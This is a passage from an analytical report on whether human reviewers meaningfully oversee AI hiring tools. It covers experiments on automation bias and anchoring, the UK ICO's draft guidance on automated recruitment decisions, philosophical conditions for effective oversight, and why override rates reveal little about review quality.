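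These answers also show why employers should be careful about relying on what reviewers say about a tool's influence. Whether New York City's law on hiring tools applies depends partly on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. A recruiter could sincerely report that she gave the score little weight even though it had changed half of her shortlists.

Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into pairs of categories. Faster sorting when white faces share a key with high-status words counts as a sign of an unconscious association. Some employers use such tests in bias training.

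Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by up to 13%. This is weak evidence that the test helps, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and people's scores did not predict their choices. The significant result linked task order to job status, not to the tool's recommendation. Even if the effect is real, the test may only have reminded people about race, without making them more likely to question the tool.

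### Recruiters who could search for themselves

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency, completed between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters consulted the tool's list of 100 recommended candidates for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695. In all, they contacted candidates about 1.35 million times.

The researchers measured fairness with a ratio that works like the one in the four-fifths rule:

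ratio = (women contacted ÷ women with CVs online) ÷ (men contacted ÷ men with CVs online)

A ratio of 1 would mean that women and men had the same chance of hearing from a recruiter.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The tool alone, if recruiters had contacted its top picks | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
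| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found in later searches | 0.876 |

The tool's own top picks were the least balanced group. Recruiters chose a fairer group from its list, and the result was most balanced when they also searched for more people. For jobs where they consulted the list, the ratio also rose as they paid candidates more attention, from 0.734 for the CVs they saw in results to 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted.

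Recruiters decided when to consult the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. The jobs where they consulted it may therefore have differed from the others from the start, so the comparison doesn't establish that consulting the list made recruiters fairer. The tool's recommendations give some evidence of such a difference. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. The two groups therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter had chosen anyone.

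The advantage of the combined process was only 0.041 (0.854 − 0.813), small enough that differences between the jobs could account for much of it. The paper's text gives the advantage as 0.063, but that figure compares the later searches (0.876) with the recruiters who skipped the list (0.813). A firmer test would be to show recruiters the list for a random half of the jobs.

The measure also compares everyone with a CV online, whether or not they were qualified for the job. An agency with many vacancies for electricians would contact more men even if it treated every applicant fairly. Results within individual job categories varied widely. Female electricians were contacted at 0.59 times the rate of male electricians, and female medical secretaries at 2.43 times the rate of male ones. Women had the lower rate in about 85% of the 87 categories.

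Being fairer to women did not seem to make the recruiters' choices worse. Jobs with higher ratios received slightly more positive replies from candidates, but the correlation was close to zero. Jobindex does not usually know who got the job, so nobody can tell whether the employers hired better people.

### Overriding the tool selectively

Professionals in Italy and Germany were much less willing to take advice than the Prolific participants. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested 1,411 of these professionals in the summer of 2023, about half from human resources and half from banking. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

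The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each personnel professional chose whom to "hire" from each of 12 pairs of applicants, then earned money for every sum that one of the chosen applicants had solved. Bankers did a similar task, choosing whom to lend to. Unlike Wilson's participants, these participants had a financial reason to choose well.

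A third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model, which considered both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

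Participants followed the two models equally often, but neither model influenced their choices much. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. The EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission unit, wrote in its summary of the study that participants "largely ignored AI advice".

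Yet the recommendations affected which groups participants favoured. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

Advice can reverse which group reviewers favour, even if they usually disregard it. Suppose reviewers consider 1,000 pairs, each with an equally good man and woman, and choose the woman in 520 of them. If a tool that favours men changes 50 of those choices, the reviewers will choose the woman in 470 pairs and the man in 530.

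Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model to favour the kind of candidate they already preferred, and followed the generic model more when it agreed with them. But participants' stated preferences influenced their choices just as strongly without a tool as with either model, which complicates this explanation. The tool did not reduce the influence of those preferences, and it may not have given participants a new way to act on them.

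In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers cannot learn which of their disagreements with the tool were mistakes.

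An older study, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), did have data on how people performed after they were hired. It examined 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against its advice. After firms introduced the test, their new hires stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

Managers who more often hired yellow applicants while green ones were available ended up with workers who left sooner. If these managers had usually made exceptions because they knew something the test missed, such as how well an applicant answered questions in the interview, their workers should have stayed at least as long as those of managers who made fewer exceptions.

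Some of the exceptions may still have been good decisions. The researchers did not assign managers to firms at random, and how long someone stays in a job is an incomplete measure of how well they do it. The test was also simpler than many current tools. But in the Joint Research Centre's later experiment, participants also did worse by overruling the model than they would have done by following it. An employer therefore cannot show a court that its reviewers improve on a tool just by listing the times they overruled it.

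### Less effort when the tool seems good

A more accurate tool might help managers who override too often, because they would trust it more. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) argues that greater accuracy can also lead people to rely on a tool too much. As the tool improves, checking it helps less often, so people make less effort and the tool replaces their judgment instead of adding to it.

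Suppose a reviewer has 100 recommendations to check and needs five minutes for each, or 500 minutes in all. If the tool is right 80 times, she can find an error for every 25 minutes of work. If it is right 90 times, each error costs her 50 minutes, and she may decide that most of the files are not worth opening. Say that she catches 60% of the weaker tool's errors but only 10% of the better tool's. Leaving aside any correct recommendations that she overrules, the results are

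- weaker tool: 80 + 12 = 92 correct decisions
- better tool: 90 + 1 = 91 correct decisions

The better tool produces a slightly worse result only because her attention falls so steeply. If she still caught 30% of its errors, it would produce a better result than the other tool, at 93.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each. He gave a random selection of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). Dell'Acqua could therefore compare their judgments with the applicants' real results, which is rarely possible in hiring.

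Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended, according to a summary by Harvard's D3 research institute. Kaya and Bogers add that experience made the problem worse. Experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, but with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. Assigning the review to the most senior person available may therefore not solve the problem.

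Some accounts of the experiment overstate its findings. Collins quotes a popular book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". A review of 44 CVs can show that recruiters made less effort, but it is too short to show that they became less skilled.

The experiment also gives employers little reason to buy a bad tool, because estimating mathematical ability from a CV is only a small part of hiring and employers have other ways to keep reviewers attentive. In Wilson's later study, people still followed recommendations they thought were poor, which suggests that doubting a tool is not enough to stop reviewers from following it. The two findings are hard to compare directly because Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the recommendations, while Wilson and her colleagues only asked people afterwards what they thought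 of it.

### Anchoring on a score

A reviewer who makes a real effort can still be influenced by a score she has already seen. Psychologists call this anchoring: people start from the first number they see and do not move far enough from it. Suppose a recruiter would have given a CV 70 points on her own. Instead, she sees the tool's score of 41 first, decides it is too low and settles on 55. If candidates need 60 points for an interview, the applicant is rejected because of the tool's score, even though the recruiter examined the file and disagreed with the tool.

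None of these experiments separates anchoring from other explanations. Wilson's participants may have anchored on the recommendations or only used them to break ties. The Joint Research Centre's experiment offers slightly better support for anchoring, because the model's grades affected people's choices even after the researchers accounted for the age, education, interview result and other details that participants could see.

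Anchoring would be less of a problem if the reviewer wrote down her own rating before she saw the tool's score. If she then changed her rating from 70 to 55, she would have to explain why, and the employer could compare the two ratings later. This would take more time than checking the tool's answer, so it might reduce the savings that led the employer to buy the tool.

### Files that nobody opens

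A ranked list also affects which candidates a person considers at all. Jobindex recruiters saw an average of 106 CVs per job, a tiny share of those in the database.

Filters have the same effect on applicants. One recruiter who used an AI tool for initial screening told Surati and colleagues that she didn't "have to necessarily double-check" whom it had filtered out, because she trusted it. Carefully reviewing the remaining candidates would not help anyone the tool had wrongly rejected, like the 30 suitable people marked red in the earlier example.

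AI can also influence a decision before it recommends anyone. The recruitment director who used AI to write scoring rubrics told the same researchers that his team had applied one without reviewing it. The rubric's seventh item did not belong, and the interviewers had not asked candidates about it, so the team ranked the candidates inappropriately. Counting how often reviewers disagreed with the tool would not have revealed the error, because there was no recommendation about a candidate to follow or override.

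Several recruiters worried about how this reliance was affecting their skills. One in her first years on the job said she was trying to become more independent of ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another used it to write screening questions about technologies she did not understand, and compared herself to someone reading from a prompter. A reviewer in that position would struggle to judge a candidate's answer or the tool's assessment of it.

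Distrust of AI did not always lead to better checking either. Some recruiters had become suspicious of CVs that matched the job too closely, since applicants can use AI to copy the wording of an advertisement, so they relied more on instinct and on whether someone seemed to fit the company's culture. This gives a person more influence over the decision, but a hunch about cultural fit is hard to check and may bring back the bias the employer hoped the tool would remove.

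The interviews are better evidence of how these problems arise than of how common they are. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and found three more participants by other means. The researchers relied on what recruiters remembered and did not measure the quality of anyone's decisions.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the candidates differed. Wilson's participants chose between people who were about equally qualified, so the recommendation could easily determine whom they chose. The Italian and German professionals saw applicants with different incomes, education and interview results. The researchers had also asked these professionals which characteristics they preferred, and showed them a summary of their answers before they began. That probably encouraged them to keep to their own views.

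The reviewers also had different options. Wilson's participants were limited to five CVs and four minutes, while a Jobindex recruiter who disliked the list could search the database and contact someone else. The candidates recruiters found this way were the most balanced group. A manager who can only approve or reject the tool's recommendations cannot correct them this way.

The same tool can seem to reduce bias in one group of reviewers and increase it in another, depending on whom each group favours without it. Wilson's participants showed no significant racial preference on their own, so a biased recommendation could only make their choices less equal. The professionals favoured women on their own. A tool that slightly favoured men might have brought them closer to equal treatment, but the generic model pushed them past it, into favouring men.

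The two experiments are more consistent than their headline results suggest. The first measured how often each shortlist matched the tool's preference, and found that people followed the advice closely. The second measured how far a higher grade raised an applicant's chances, and found that people followed the advice only loosely. In both, a biased tool changed which groups were chosen. EU Policy Lab (2025) similarly concluded from the Joint Research Centre's results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

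Jobindex is the main exception, and it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Of the three studies, only Jobindex observed recruiters doing their ordinary work, with real vacancies and the freedom to look further. But unlike the other two, it did not randomly assign the recommendations people saw. It is therefore weaker evidence than the experiments on whether biased advice can change people's choices, but better evidence that recruiters with time and alternatives can produce a fairer list than the tool would.

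None of the three studies tested managers who have to confirm hundreds of rejections. Wilson's participants compared five people at a time, the professionals compared two, and the Jobindex recruiters were looking for people to contact. A manager with 600 low-scoring files has less time for each one and less reason to think it is worth opening. If Dell'Acqua is right about effort, the manager will probably correct fewer of the tool's mistakes than any of these reviewers did.

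## What a reviewer needs for the review to count

An employer controls much of what determines whether a manager can disagree with a tool, including how many files she gets, what the dashboard shows her, and what happens to her if she overrules a score. UK practice is useful for studying these conditions because the ICO has examined how employers review candidates and drafted guidance on what it expects of them.

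### "Decision support" at more than 30 employers

Most of the employers that spoke to the ICO for *Recruitment rewired* described their tools as decision support. They reasoned that a person was making the decisions because hiring managers had to look at the scores and choose by hand who would go forward. The evidence suggested otherwise, because managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

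Employers who reason this way overlook the applicants the tool rejected. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of a tool that cuts 500 CVs to a shortlist of ten, after which a manager glances at the list and invites all ten. The firm thinks this is likely to be a solely automated decision in both the EU and the UK. Suppose the manager instead reads the ten CVs closely and drops three. She has now made real decisions about ten people, but the tool has still rejected the other 490.

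The ICO found that many employers called their tools decision support and did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not set up the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which they could adapt.

The ICO's main finding is that many employers that automate recruitment are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. It talked to employers that volunteered, but did not audit them or study what happened to the candidates. The finding is still fairly strong evidence about the decision-support label, because employers had good reason to describe their review process favourably.

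### The manager who glanced and the recruiter who read

The example of 1,000 applications is based on an ICO case in which a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The employer had trained the manager to review all the scores, and the tool gave her each candidate's answers along with the colour. But she only glanced at the red candidates before rejecting them, which the ICO called rubber-stamping.

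In the example where the review did count, a tool ranks candidates on their answers to interview questions. Before deciding who progresses, a recruiter weighs every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also consult their CVs.

The two cases probably differ because the recruiter used the material she had on every candidate, not because she had CVs. The first manager also had enough material to form her own view of a red candidate. The ICO does not say how often the recruiter disagreed with the ranking, so a recruiter who reads everything and always agrees could presumably pass too.

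Two candidates rated amber could have different rights if the manager opened only one of their files. An employer that wants to respect those rights therefore has to record, for each candidate, whether the manager opened the file.

### Six conditions, and what happens without them

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guidance page on automated decision-making (ADM), a reviewer should review the decision at a point where she can affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system, and consider the relevant data. The ICO wants her to meet these conditions every time she makes a decision about someone. The list is not exhaustive. It does not include time or freedom from pressure, but a reviewer without them will struggle to meet the five listed conditions.

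Authority is the easiest condition to write into a policy. The ICO says in its separate draft guidance on recruitment that if a reviewer has no power to overturn the tool's recommendation, the decision is solely automated even if she has reviewed the information. A recruiter may have that power but find it harder to use, for example if she can reject a candidate marked red on her own but needs a director's signature to advance one. She must also be able to use her authority before the decision takes effect. If the system sends rejection emails at midnight and she reads the files the next morning, her review amounts to complaint handling.

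A reviewer most clearly lacks access to evidence when a dashboard shows her only a score of 41. She can confirm that the score is below the threshold, but not that the candidate deserved it.

It is less clear how much evidence the reviewer must consider. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews "that data" before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. But the clock would record the same late arrivals if the employee's supervisor had agreed to a later start, just as accurate timecards could count against the employee who was on protected leave. A review can therefore count in the UK even if it misses a decisive fact. Colorado's requirement to consider the relevant primary evidence protects the employee better here.

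A reviewer who takes a score seriously may still misread it if she lacks competence. She might think that 41 means a 41% chance of doing well in the job, when it is a weighted total of traits the tool has inferred. Or she might know that a candidate scored poorly on "adaptability" without knowing that the tool judged it from one written answer. The ICO warns that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge fully, so training in how to operate the tool is not enough.

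A reviewer's training and authority make little difference if she has too little time to use them. If an employer expects a manager to clear 120 files an hour, she has 30 seconds for each.

Pressure to agree with the tool can undermine a review just as effectively and is harder to notice. An employer might ask a manager for a written justification whenever she overrides the tool but never when she follows it, or question her about every red candidate who later performs badly at interview. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a law firm's account, records an earlier statement by the regulator that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system. The regulator also treated routine agreement as a warning sign if reviewers could not show that they had genuinely assessed the output.

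The employers in *Recruitment rewired* most clearly failed the coverage condition. A manager may meet the other five conditions for the green candidates but none for the red ones. The ICO rules out occasional spot checks as a solution because candidates outside the sample still receive no review.

### Why helping to design the tool is not enough

Hiring managers and psychologists often help to configure the model, choose which traits matter and set their weights. The ICO does not count this as human involvement in a rejection that nobody reviewed, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person and so cannot change that person's result.

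The reply has some merit because the ICO accepts that people can decide in advance by setting a simple rule. A business that chooses which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and its software only applies it. The same applies to "kill questions" about the right to work. By contrast, when a lettings platform's software assesses someone's rental history and behaviour and then refuses a lease, the ICO says the system has made a decision.

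An employer that rejects everyone without a driving licence has already decided what happens to an applicant who has none. If it instead rejects everyone who scores below 60, it has chosen only the threshold, and the software's scores determine who falls below it. The people who chose to penalise career gaps did not know that one applicant's gap was parental leave, and they were not there when the tool scored her.

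A multiple-choice test falls between these two cases because it has a fixed answer key, which makes a pass mark look like a simple rule. The ICO's recruitment draft describes a company that uses such a test to eliminate half its candidates without anyone considering their overall performance, and treats this as solely automated. In the draft's good-practice version, the company gives the scores some weight but eliminates nobody on them alone, and people also score an interview and a group exercise. The draft predates the 2025 Act, and the final guidance would be more useful if it explained how a pass mark differs from a kill question.

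### Draft guidance with no final version

The ICO (2026) consulted on the general guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and it does not appear to be final as of December 2026. The ICO had earlier scheduled the final version for spring 2026, but by July its *Technology* page, which tracks guidance in preparation, listed it for winter 2026. On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising, still described the ICO's products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The separate recruitment guidance is also a draft.

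The details, including the five criteria and the position on spot checks, could therefore change. An employer would be unwise to wait until they are settled before dealing with rubber-stamping, because Article 22A is already in force and the ICO's older guidance also rejected token involvement.

The ICO now has a legal duty to prepare a more authoritative document, a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but it is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

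### Fifty minutes or fifty hours

The conditions are easy to accept in principle and expensive to meet for the 600 red candidates:

- at five seconds each: 600 × 5 seconds = 3,000 seconds = 50 minutes
- at five minutes each: 600 × 5 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

A manager who could spare two hours a day would need 25 working days for the longer review, and some candidates would have taken other jobs by then.

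The ICO sets no minimum time, and five minutes is not always necessary. If a job requires a nursing qualification and an applicant's CV lists none, 30 seconds may be enough. If 400 of the red files are this simple and the other 200 need five minutes each, the review takes 20 hours. But the manager has to find out from each file whether the case is simple, because if she assumes it is when she sees that the file is red, she is only glancing at it again.

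Twenty hours may still be more than the employer will pay for, and it then has three options.

The employer can have the software reject fewer people. Kill questions could remove applicants who don't meet a legal requirement, and if they removed 200 of the 600, reading the other 400 at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. The employer could also close the vacancy after 300 applications and have someone read them all in 25 hours. Both options can still be unfair. The ICO warns that software can wrongly flag someone as having no right to work, and closing early shuts out good candidates who hear about the job late.

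An employer can assign more staff. Five reviewers could each read red files for ten hours, although all five would need the training and authority, and they might apply different standards. Whether the employer can afford this depends more on the number of applications per vacancy than on the total. In the ICO's example of 10,000 applications for 100 places, spending five minutes on each application would take 833 hours, or a little over eight hours per hire. At the same rate, an employer with 1,000 applications for one job would spend 83 hours on a single hire.

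The employer can instead accept that the rejections are automated and apply the safeguards. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, expects many employers with large numbers of applicants to choose this option because reviewing everyone will often be impractical. In the EU, the employer would first need to qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions.

The safeguards take little time only while few people use them. In the earlier example, 5% of the red candidates contested their rejection, which required two and a half hours of reading. If half of them did, it would take 25 hours. DLA Piper observes that candidates increasingly exercise their data rights, often with AI-written requests, so employers should not count on the lower figure.

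A low contest rate also harms candidates. In the earlier example, 30 of the red candidates were suitable. If they contest at the same 5% rate as everyone else, only one or two will get a second look.

An employer can help candidates recognise errors by telling them exactly what the software checks. In an example from the ICO's recruitment draft, a firm receives 20,000 applications and buys software that is 99.9% accurate, so it expects to wrongly reject about 20 suitable candidates. The firm tells everyone that the software removes only people who do not meet the stated minimum criteria, so a rejected candidate who meets them knows that something has gone wrong.

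Relying on candidates to detect errors works much less well for a suitability score. A candidate can check whether she has the required degree, but has almost no way to tell whether a score of 41 understates her adaptability. Accepting automation therefore seems reasonable for published minimum criteria, while the case for reading the files is much stronger for inferred traits.

### What makes a reviewer effective in philosophical terms

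Legal tests ask whether a person took part in a decision. A broader question is what enables a person to supervise a machine at all. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer it with ideas from philosophy, law, psychology and computer science. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do so only if she has

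- causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects,
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about the risk,
- self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and carry it out, and
- fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role is for.

They regard the first three as sufficient for moral responsibility, which gives them a compact formula: effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

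| Sterz and colleagues' condition | Closest requirement for a review that counts | The manager with 600 red files |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to change the result in time | Has it, if she can advance a red candidate |
| Epistemic access | Evidence and competence | Could have it, but does not open the answers |
| Self-control | Enough time and freedom from pressure | Doubtful after several hundred files |
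| Fitting intentions | None on the ICO's list | May mainly want to finish |

The philosophical account gives a reason for the two conditions missing from the ICO's five. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles. She has a working stop button and knows how to use it, but the job is so dull that she, like any ordinary person, cannot sustain the attention it demands. Reading hundreds of similar CVs could have the same effect, so an employer that allows 50 hours for review should not schedule them all in one week. Sterz and colleagues also use "pseudo-options" for controls that only appear to work, such as a broken stop button. A "refer to director" button would be a pseudo-option, giving the reviewer false authority, if the director always upheld the tool's output.

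Fitting intentions are harder to require by law. A reviewer who studied every file, understood every score and deliberately rejected older applicants would meet the ICO's five criteria, and only discrimination law would stop her. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of jobs and software, says designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work can make good intentions more likely. That is a reasonable aim for a recruiter who meets candidates, but it would probably be hard to achieve for someone confirming 600 rejections.

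The law is stricter than the philosophy about how many cases a person must review. A reviewer may have all four capacities but use them on only a sample of cases. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the supplier, but the ICO would still ask what happened to any applicant whose file nobody opened.

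### Four ways to arrange the work

Employers can also change the order in which reviewers see information, or add steps to the review. The evidence for these choices is uneven, and the recruitment studies by Wilson, Gaudeul, Dell'Acqua, Kaya and their colleagues tested only some of them, mostly indirectly.

Hiding the score has the best support, because Wilson's participants chose more evenly without recommendations than with biased ones. But the employer loses whatever the tool gets right, and reviewers keep their own preferences. For a rejection pile, the employer could hide only the colours and mix the red and amber files. The manager then couldn't rush through the red ones, but she would have to read every file in the pile, so the employer would lose most of the time it hoped to save.

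Having reviewers judge an applicant before seeing the score is a compromise that should reduce anchoring, but none of the four studies compared it with showing the score first. The nearest evidence from recruiters at work, if anything, points the other way. Kaya and Bogers found the most balanced choices among recruiters who had looked at the tool's list before searching. That comparison was not randomised, and it may not apply to a manager who can only confirm or reverse rejections, because that manager cannot go on to search for other applicants.

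Written reasons are more clearly useful as proof than as a way to improve judgment. The ICO asks employers to record how the person was involved in the decision, and its draft recruitment guidance asks them to log each override. If reviewers have to explain only their overrides, agreeing is easier, so an employer should ask for a reason in both cases. Writing one for each of the 600 red files would add five hours, at 30 seconds each. A manager could still paste "insufficient experience" into all of them, and the recruitment studies do not show whether requiring reasons makes reviewers more careful.

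A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each would independently catch 40% of the tool's errors, together they would catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). But if the second reviewer sees both the score and her colleague's approval, she has two reasons to agree, and the gain will be smaller. Adding her also doubles the review time from 50 hours to 100, which makes a second review more plausible for 20 dismissals a year than for hundreds of rejections. The four studies did not test adding a second reviewer either.

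An employer could also change what the tool shows. Kaya and Bogers cite research in which software gave people gender-balanced lists of candidates to assess. This reduced gender bias in some professions, but not in those where the people choosing had strong preferences.

Sterz and colleagues describe another approach, in which the software returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer stands, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In experiments outside hiring, researchers found that this made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

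Suppose a hiring tool returned only "reject" for 480 of the red candidates and "reject or interview" for the other 120. The manager would review only the 120 uncertain cases, which would take ten hours instead of 50. The probability would be hard to guarantee, because employers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed. Under the ICO's test, the 480 rejections would be solely automated. An employer could still use this method if it applied the safeguards to those 480 candidates, but it could not present the ten hours as a review of all 600.

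### Can oversight rules legitimise a bad tool?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight and doubts that oversight rules deliver what they promise. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that combining people and software reliably produces better decisions than either would make alone, so requiring oversight may mainly make imperfect systems look acceptable. It is also somewhat odd to buy software to avoid the faults of human judgment and then ask the same people to supervise it.

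This objection is stronger in hiring law. Suppose a recruiter reads all 1,000 files carefully and, like most of Wilson's participants, still follows a biased tool. Because her involvement is meaningful, the UK rules on automated decisions no longer apply and the candidates lose those rules' safeguards, even though women's selection rate may still be only 64% of men's.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught errors by automated systems, and researchers have learned more about what helps operators do so. This is enough to reject the claim that oversight never works, but an employer cannot assume that its own reviewers will catch errors. People can also contribute knowledge the software lacks, such as why someone was absent, even if their judgment is generally no better than the software's.

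Another reply is that human review need not be the only safeguard. The ICO also expects employers to assess a tool's risks before using it and to monitor it for bias, and discrimination law applies no matter who or what read the files. Green's objection is strongest against an employer or regulator that accepts the presence of a reviewer as evidence that the tool is fair. It is much weaker against a rule that gives rejected candidates someone to appeal to. Sterz and colleagues report that Green would require evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. In its drafts, the ICO asks employers to record what reviewers do, which is less than Green would require.

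### The reviewer who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish raised the concern that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", her term for people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In this case, the damage to the person's reputation protects the system's.

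The manager in the ICO's case could easily end up in this position. In training, she was told to review every score. If a red candidate complains, her employer can say that she ignored her instructions, and may not mention that following them would have taken 50 hours.

The law offers the manager some protection, because the employer remains responsible for its decisions under both discrimination and data protection law. That determines who compensates the candidate, but it does not stop the employer from disciplining her. Sterz and colleagues' account also gives her a moral defence, though it may not persuade her boss. She does not meet their conditions for responsibility if she lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent the mistake.

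Reviewers who have no real choice may not feel responsible for the decision. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. Overseeing a drone is very different from reviewing hiring decisions, but the result gives employers some reason to doubt that a named reviewer will be careful because she will have to answer for the outcome. If she has no real choice, naming her may expose her to blame without making her feel that the decision is hers.

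The experiment does not show whom outsiders would blame. Bartling and Fischbacher's players mostly punished the person who had freely made the unfair choice, and a rejected candidate who sees a manager's name on the email will probably assume that the manager chose freely too. An employer that wants to treat its reviewers fairly should record how many files each reviewer was given, how much time they were allowed, and what they decided.

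## How to test whether review changes decisions

Records of how many files a manager received and how long she spent on them can reveal that she never reviewed them, but not whether a genuine review did any good. Testing that requires an estimate of how many of the tool's mistakes she corrected and how many new ones she made. Overrides are much easier to count, but the total doesn't distinguish corrections from new mistakes.

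### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of a tool's recommendations that the reviewer reverses. For a pile of rejections, it depends on three numbers:

- e, the share of the tool's rejections that are wrong
- d, the share of those wrong rejections that the reviewer catches
- f, the share of correct rejections that she wrongly reverses

The two results that matter are then

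override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

share of the pile still wrongly rejected = e(1 − d)

Suppose the tool is wrong about one in ten of the 600 red candidates (e = 0.10), twice the error rate assumed earlier, and the manager now reads the files. She catches 20% of the errors (d = 0.20) and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct rejections (f = 0.02).

- suitable people she rescues = 600 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 12
- unsuitable people she advances = 600 × 0.90 × 0.02 ≈ 11
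- suitable people still rejected = 600 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 48
- override rate = 0.020 + 0.018 = 3.8%

The 3.8% override rate does not by itself show that the employer's manager thinks for herself. A manager who reversed 3.8% of the rejections at random would have the same rate and would reinstate only about two suitable people. The table compares four managers who each reverse about 23 of the 600 rejections.

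| Manager | d | f | Suitable people rescued | Unsuitable people advanced | Suitable people still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses only wrong rejections | 38% | 0% | 23 | 0 | 37 |
| The manager in the example | 20% | 2% | 12 | 11 | 48 |
| Reverses files at random | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2 | 21 | 58 |
| Reverses only correct rejections | 0% | 4.2% | 0 | 23 | 60 |

An override rate of zero is easier to interpret than a high one, provided someone has measured the tool's errors separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, treats an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors as not reviewing. Frequent corrections are not necessarily good ones, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the correction rate. In Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study, the managers who made the most exceptions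 to a job test hired people who left sooner.

The rate of disagreement can also change because the tool has changed. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited a tool that uses fixed cut-offs to sort CVs into priority groups for academic hiring committees. As the tool learned from more examples, its confidence increased, which pushed CVs across the cut-offs. Its agreement with the correct groups fell from 0.92 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect, although it ranked the CVs as well as before. A reviewer whose judgment stayed the same would have disagreed with such a tool more often.

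Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, a theory about how well people tell a signal from noise. In its terms, d is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Together they separate a reviewer's ability to recognise errors from her willingness to reverse the tool:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The manager in the example scores −0.84 − (−2.05) = 1.21, and someone who reverses rejections at random scores 0. If her boss told her to be more generous, she might catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reverse 17% of the correct rejections. Her sensitivity would be about the same, but she would send 36 suitable people and about 92 unsuitable ones to interview. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much an interview costs.

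### A second decision without the score

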